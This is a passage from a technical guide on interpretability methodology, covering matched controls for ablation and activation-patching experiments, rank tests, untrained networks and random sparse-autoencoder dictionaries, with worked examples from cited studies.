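5. The results with and without position 0, and whether that position held a BOS token. The same applies to explained variance. If extreme vectors occur elsewhere, a third result should exclude those too.
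6. The range of results across several SAEs, if the claim is about the language model and not one particular SAE.

If an effect disappears when position 0 is excluded, the researcher should report it as a result about that position. If it remains but varies widely between ordinary tokens, a single number describes the latent poorly, and the researcher should show the distribution.

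## Comparing a component with matched controls

An ablation effect is hard to interpret on its own, even when the researcher has chosen the replacement value and the token positions well. If ablating a head lowers the right answer's score by 0.3, the head may contribute something specific to the task, or any disturbance to that layer may lower the score by about as much. The researcher can distinguish the two by ablating comparable components in the same way, as matched controls.

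### What a control has to share

A control should share the tested component's layer, type and position, and its ablation should change the activations by a similar amount.

The layer matters because equally large disturbances can do far more damage at one depth than at another. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in layer 2 of a 32-layer model and the right answer's score falls by 0.30.

| Controls | Average effect | Tested head's effect, relative to the controls |
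|---|---|---|
| 20 random heads from the whole model | 0.10 | 3 times |
| 20 random heads from layer 2 | 0.25 | 1.2 times |

The first comparison makes the head look special, but the second suggests that most of its advantage comes from being in layer 2, which makes random heads from other layers a poor control.

In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an edit's effect can depend on depth in six models that answer questions about images. At each layer in turn, they deleted the image's contribution to the residual stream and rescaled every deletion to the same root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared change). They used 48 questions to find the layer after which the effect stayed below about a tenth of its peak. This layer was 33% to 63% of the way through the network, depending on the model. On 72 other questions, the same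 edit had 13.78 to 26.10 times as much effect before that layer as after it.

The "boundary" in the paper's title is this depth, not an edge of the input or sequence. Zhou and colleagues note that a smooth decline would also satisfy their rule. Even so, a control from the last third of one of these models would probably have a smaller effect than almost any component near the beginning.

The control's type matters because a whole feed-forward layer usually writes much more to the residual stream than a single head does. The size of the change matters for the same reason. For example, median-sized activations were a weak control for massive ones.

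### Components that matter for any text

Two heads in the same layer can differ in how much the network depends on them overall. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that controls should also match this general importance. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue.

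One test ranked components by how much of the cue's effect on a single word of the explanation each one carried. On a first set of questions, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen components of the same layers and types. To confirm this on separate questions, Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the effect be at least 2 standard deviations and that the top components recover at least twice as much of it as the random ones. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations and the ratio was 1.85, so both fell short. The fall from 2.42 to 1.85 may mean that some of the top components had ranked high by chance.

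The next test used a pathway already known to work, consisting of 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B. In an earlier test with 35 questions and a different kind of cue, these components recovered 91% of the cue's effect at the token where the model chose its answer. That was 2.85 times as much as the matched random components recovered. When Eftekharizadeh scored the same pathway over the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. The pathway had not changed, so the new score must have been worse at distinguishing it from other components.

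Small disturbances that add up over many tokens could explain this. In the following example, the pathway mainly affects the answer, and both ablations slightly disturb 100 other tokens.

| | Effect at the answer token | Effect at each of 100 other tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pathway | 1.00 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Random component | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.05 |
| Ratio | 20 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Difference | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

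Summing over tokens is still useful for an early SAE latent whose effect appears several tokens later. The researcher should then report the difference from the control as well as the ratio, because the disturbance common to both cancels in the difference. The difference will be noisier than one measured at a single token, since every extra token adds random variation.

The random controls in these tests matched the tested components in layer and type but not in general importance, so they fell short of the standard that Eftekharizadeh proposes. To meet it, a researcher could ablate each candidate control on unrelated text and choose those whose ablation does about as much damage there as ablating the tested component. Matching on the task itself would be circular, because controls chosen for damaging the task as much as the tested component could not then be found to damage it less.

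### Copying activations to the wrong position

Position needs its own control in activation patching. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The output moved by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue. This looked like evidence that the explanation used what the model had computed about the cue. But copying from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved the output by 0.189. The two results split into a shared and a cue-specific part:

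shared = (0.194 + 0.189)/2 = 0.1915

cue-specific = (0.189 − 0.194)/2 = −0.0025.

Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to an alignment error. Leaving out the cue sentence had shortened the sequence, so copying by index put activations from the cue's words onto words of the question. When a neutral sentence of equal length replaced the cue, the shared part was −0.005 and the cue-specific part −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

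The same mistake is easy to make when testing for first-token effects, because adding or removing a BOS token shifts every later token by one place. If a BOS token is added, a copy from position 12 of the original run should go to position 13 of the new run.

### Perturbations of equal size

Researchers often erase a direction from an activation instead of ablating a whole component. Erasing a control direction of the same length can change the activation by a different amount. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but erasing the first from the activation (10, 1) removes a vector of length 10, while erasing the second removes a vector of length 1.

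This problem affected the only result in Eftekharizadeh's study that passed all its criteria. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the part of the activation along a direction fitted to the cue had more effect than doing the same with either of two control directions. But the cue edits were about 3 times as large as the edits for one control and about 12 times as large as those for the other. The larger effect may therefore have come from the size of the edits.

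A researcher can rescale the control edits to match in size, as Zhou and colleagues did across layers. They caution that edits of equal size can still differ in direction, in the information they target and in the path by which they reach the output. Direction is particularly important in large models. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 with any given direction. If later layers mainly read a few directions, most random edits will barely change what those layers read, so a random edit of equal size can also be too weak a control.

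Two harder controls address this. One is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the real activations, so it tends to point where activations vary most. The other is a direction fitted by the same procedure as the tested one, but with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh used both in Llama-3.2-3B, where the tested direction predicted the differences between prompts with different cues very well (*R*² = 0.95).

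| Control | Size of its edit, relative to the cue edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction with matched covariance | about 1.9 | The cue direction had more effect in all three repetitions |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | 0.83 to 1.04 | Reproduced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect |

With only the first control, the cue direction would have looked successful. The second control shows that most of the effect did not require the correct labels, perhaps because a direction fitted to scrambled labels still comes from real differences between prompts at the same token. The whole effect was also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Scrambling changes which pairs of options the fit combines, so Eftekharizadeh presents the scrambled-label control as a stress test, not as a way of isolating the cue's identity.

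### Varying the component and the boundary together

None of these controls shows whether an effect depends on a boundary. For that, the researcher needs to vary two things separately: whether the component is intact or ablated, and whether the boundary is near or far. The content should stay the same, so the "near" and "far" images should be two crops of one photograph. Suppose an image classifier gets these results:

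| | Accuracy, filter intact | Accuracy, filter ablated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object near the border | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Object away from the border | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

The ablation lowers performance by 30 points near the border and by 4 points away from it, so 26 of the 30 points depend on the border. A researcher who tested only objects near the border would have attributed the whole 30-point drop to the filter's work on the object.

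The 26 points have at least two possible causes. The filter may help the network handle borders, for example by correcting the low values that padding produces. Or the ablation may cause the difference by disturbing the network more near the border. Suppose the filter's map has 14 by 14 cells, with an activation of 6 in each of the 52 border cells and 1 in each of the other 144. The pooled mean is (52 × 6 + 144 × 1)/196 ≈ 2.3, so mean ablation changes each border cell by about 3.7 and each inner cell by about 1.3.

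To distinguish these explanations, the researcher should repeat all four measurements with matched control filters, changing each control's activations by the same amount as the tested filter's at each location. If changing the controls also causes a loss about 26 points larger near the border than away from it, the network is simply more fragile there. If it causes a loss of 24 points near the border and 3 away from it, the difference is 21 points, which leaves 5 of the 26 attributable to the tested filter.

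A loss specific to the tested filter could still come from an unsuitable replacement value. The researcher should also try values that the filter produces on real images, such as its activation at the same location in another photograph. If the border-dependent loss remains, the filter carries information about the content at that location. If the loss disappears, the network may need only the constant border response, which this replacement preserves. That response might be the filter's contribution to handling borders, or later layers might merely rely on it as a constant.

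Reducing the constant response in steps helps with this last uncertainty. A loss that grows steadily from the first small reduction suggests that later layers use the response, while a sudden collapse once the activation leaves its usual range suggests that the replacement is causing the damage. Neither pattern is conclusive, because layers that do use the response may also have a threshold.

The calculation also depends on the scale. Suppose the intact network scores 60% near the border and 98.3% away from it, and ablation lowers these to 30% and 94.3%. The losses are again 30 and 4 points, but the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 3.5 in both places. The 26-point difference could arise just because accuracy away from the border was close to its maximum. Reporting the result in odds or logits as well as percentage points would show this.

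### Rank tests against random components

The researcher also needs to judge whether the tested component differs from its controls by more than chance. A rank test does this without assuming that the effects follow any particular distribution. If *B* is the number of controls and *b* is the number whose effect is at least as large as the tested component's, the one-sided p-value is

p = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

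The 1s count the tested component itself. If it were no different from 19 controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it would rank first one time in 20. A one-sided p-value therefore cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 controls. With 9 controls, the lowest possible value is 0.10, and with 99 it is 0.01. If one of 19 controls does better than the tested component, p is 2/20, or 0.10. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula for their accuracy comparisons, with 10,000 random rearrangements of their data in place of control components.

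Matching by layer can leave too few controls. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, so a head has 11 controls and p cannot fall below 1/12, or 0.083. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer, which lowers the minimum to 0.031. Running more prompts makes the estimate of each head's effect more precise but adds no controls. The researcher can include heads from neighbouring layers, which makes the matching somewhat looser, or test a group of heads together. There are 220 ways to choose three heads from 12, so p for a group of three can be as low as 1/220, or 0.0045.

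The formula is valid only if the researcher chose the component for a reason other than its effect, such as its attention pattern. If they ablated all 32 heads in a layer and kept the one with the largest effect, it ranks first by construction. Measuring it again on new prompts can show that its lead is stable. But every layer has some head that ranks first, so even a stable lead is weak evidence of a special function.

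A rank also doesn't measure how much the component's effect differs from the controls' effects. An effect of 0.30 ranks first whether the strongest control has an effect of 0.29 or 0.03, so the researcher should show the controls' individual effects next to the p-value.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture and receives the same inputs as the trained one, but it has learned nothing. If a result appears in both, training is not needed to explain it.

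In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. One had its original weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix; one of these also had random word embeddings, while the other kept the trained ones. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random noise in place of a word's embedding each time the word appeared.

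They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested whether each description predicted where the latent fired. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. A description that predicts where a latent fires therefore does not show that the latent reflects something the model learned.

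Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. In the random models, latents tended to fire on one or a few words at every depth, while in the trained models, later layers had latents that fired on a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score cannot show whether an SAE has captured what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

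The type of random network also matters. Networks given random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model with its initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the size of the weights changes during training. Random weights of the trained size are therefore the stricter control.

An untrained network with the same padding and causal mask is useful for inspecting activations before any ablation. Its activations can reveal the frame that zero padding creates around the edges of an image, and the effect of averaging over fewer tokens near the start of a text. An untrained network is not useful for measuring how ablation affects a learned task, because its accuracy is already at chance.

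### Random dictionaries

A related control keeps the trained language model but randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds. In one version they froze the encoder at random values and trained the rest, and in another they did the same with the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

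The next table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 active latents per token. The description score works much as in the untrained-network experiment. Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its language as French.

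| Measure | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its initial value can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which is substantial given that two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 at this and higher numbers of active latents. With a frozen encoder, the score was 0.63, and only about 30% of latents had a description score above 0.7. Training the directions therefore makes a difference, though less than one might expect.

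The editing result is the most relevant to ablation. The SAE has 73,728 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, and the test learns which latents to change. With so many directions to choose from, the test can probably combine random ones into an edit that works. Success then shows that the chosen group can change the model's answer, but not that its individual latents correspond to anything the model uses. A researcher who ablates a group of latents should also ablate a group chosen by the same procedure from a random dictionary, and compare the two effects.

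### Comparing circuits found near and far from a boundary

A researcher might instead search for a circuit twice, once with inputs near a boundary and once with inputs far from it, and treat any differences as evidence of specialised components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* why this comparison needs a control. They did not test whether circuits specialise by token position, so their results apply to boundaries only by analogy.

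Researchers searched for circuits that copy a sequence of tokens in five Pythia models, using four groups of tokens from rare to common and a fifth condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same group of tokens. Connections found for only one group generally also helped when tested on the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

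Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could find a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used separate groups of components for the two rules. The same tests detected this separation, which makes the negative result for common and rare tokens more convincing. However, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

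The equivalent procedure for boundaries is to repeat the search within each condition, then test the circuit found near the boundary on inputs far from it, and vice versa. If both circuits work equally well on both sets of inputs, the differences between their components are not evidence that the network handles the boundary separately.

### Which boundary artefacts each control detects

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
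|---|---|---|
| Component with the same layer, type and position | A reaction to disturbing anything at that place, such as position 0 | An effect specific to the tested component, such as the loss of a constant that later layers need |
| Equal-sized change in another direction | Damage from the size of the change alone | A dormant pathway that only the tested direction activates |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | A general effect of fitting and editing at that token | A boundary that goes with the labels, such as one class of object usually appearing at the edge of the picture |
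| Two-by-two design | An effect that changes with distance from the boundary | An out-of-range replacement that does equal damage everywhere |
| Untrained network | Padding frames, and longer vectors near the start of a text | Learned attention sinks, massive activations and border detectors |
| Random dictionary | A score that learned directions are not needed to reach, whether or not a boundary is involved | The influence of a huge vector at position 0, which both dictionaries have to reconstruct |

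A filter that responds to padding can easily pass a comparison with random filters from the same layers, as the 81 padding filters in ResNet-50 did. Blank images and shifted objects are better tests of what such a filter responds to.
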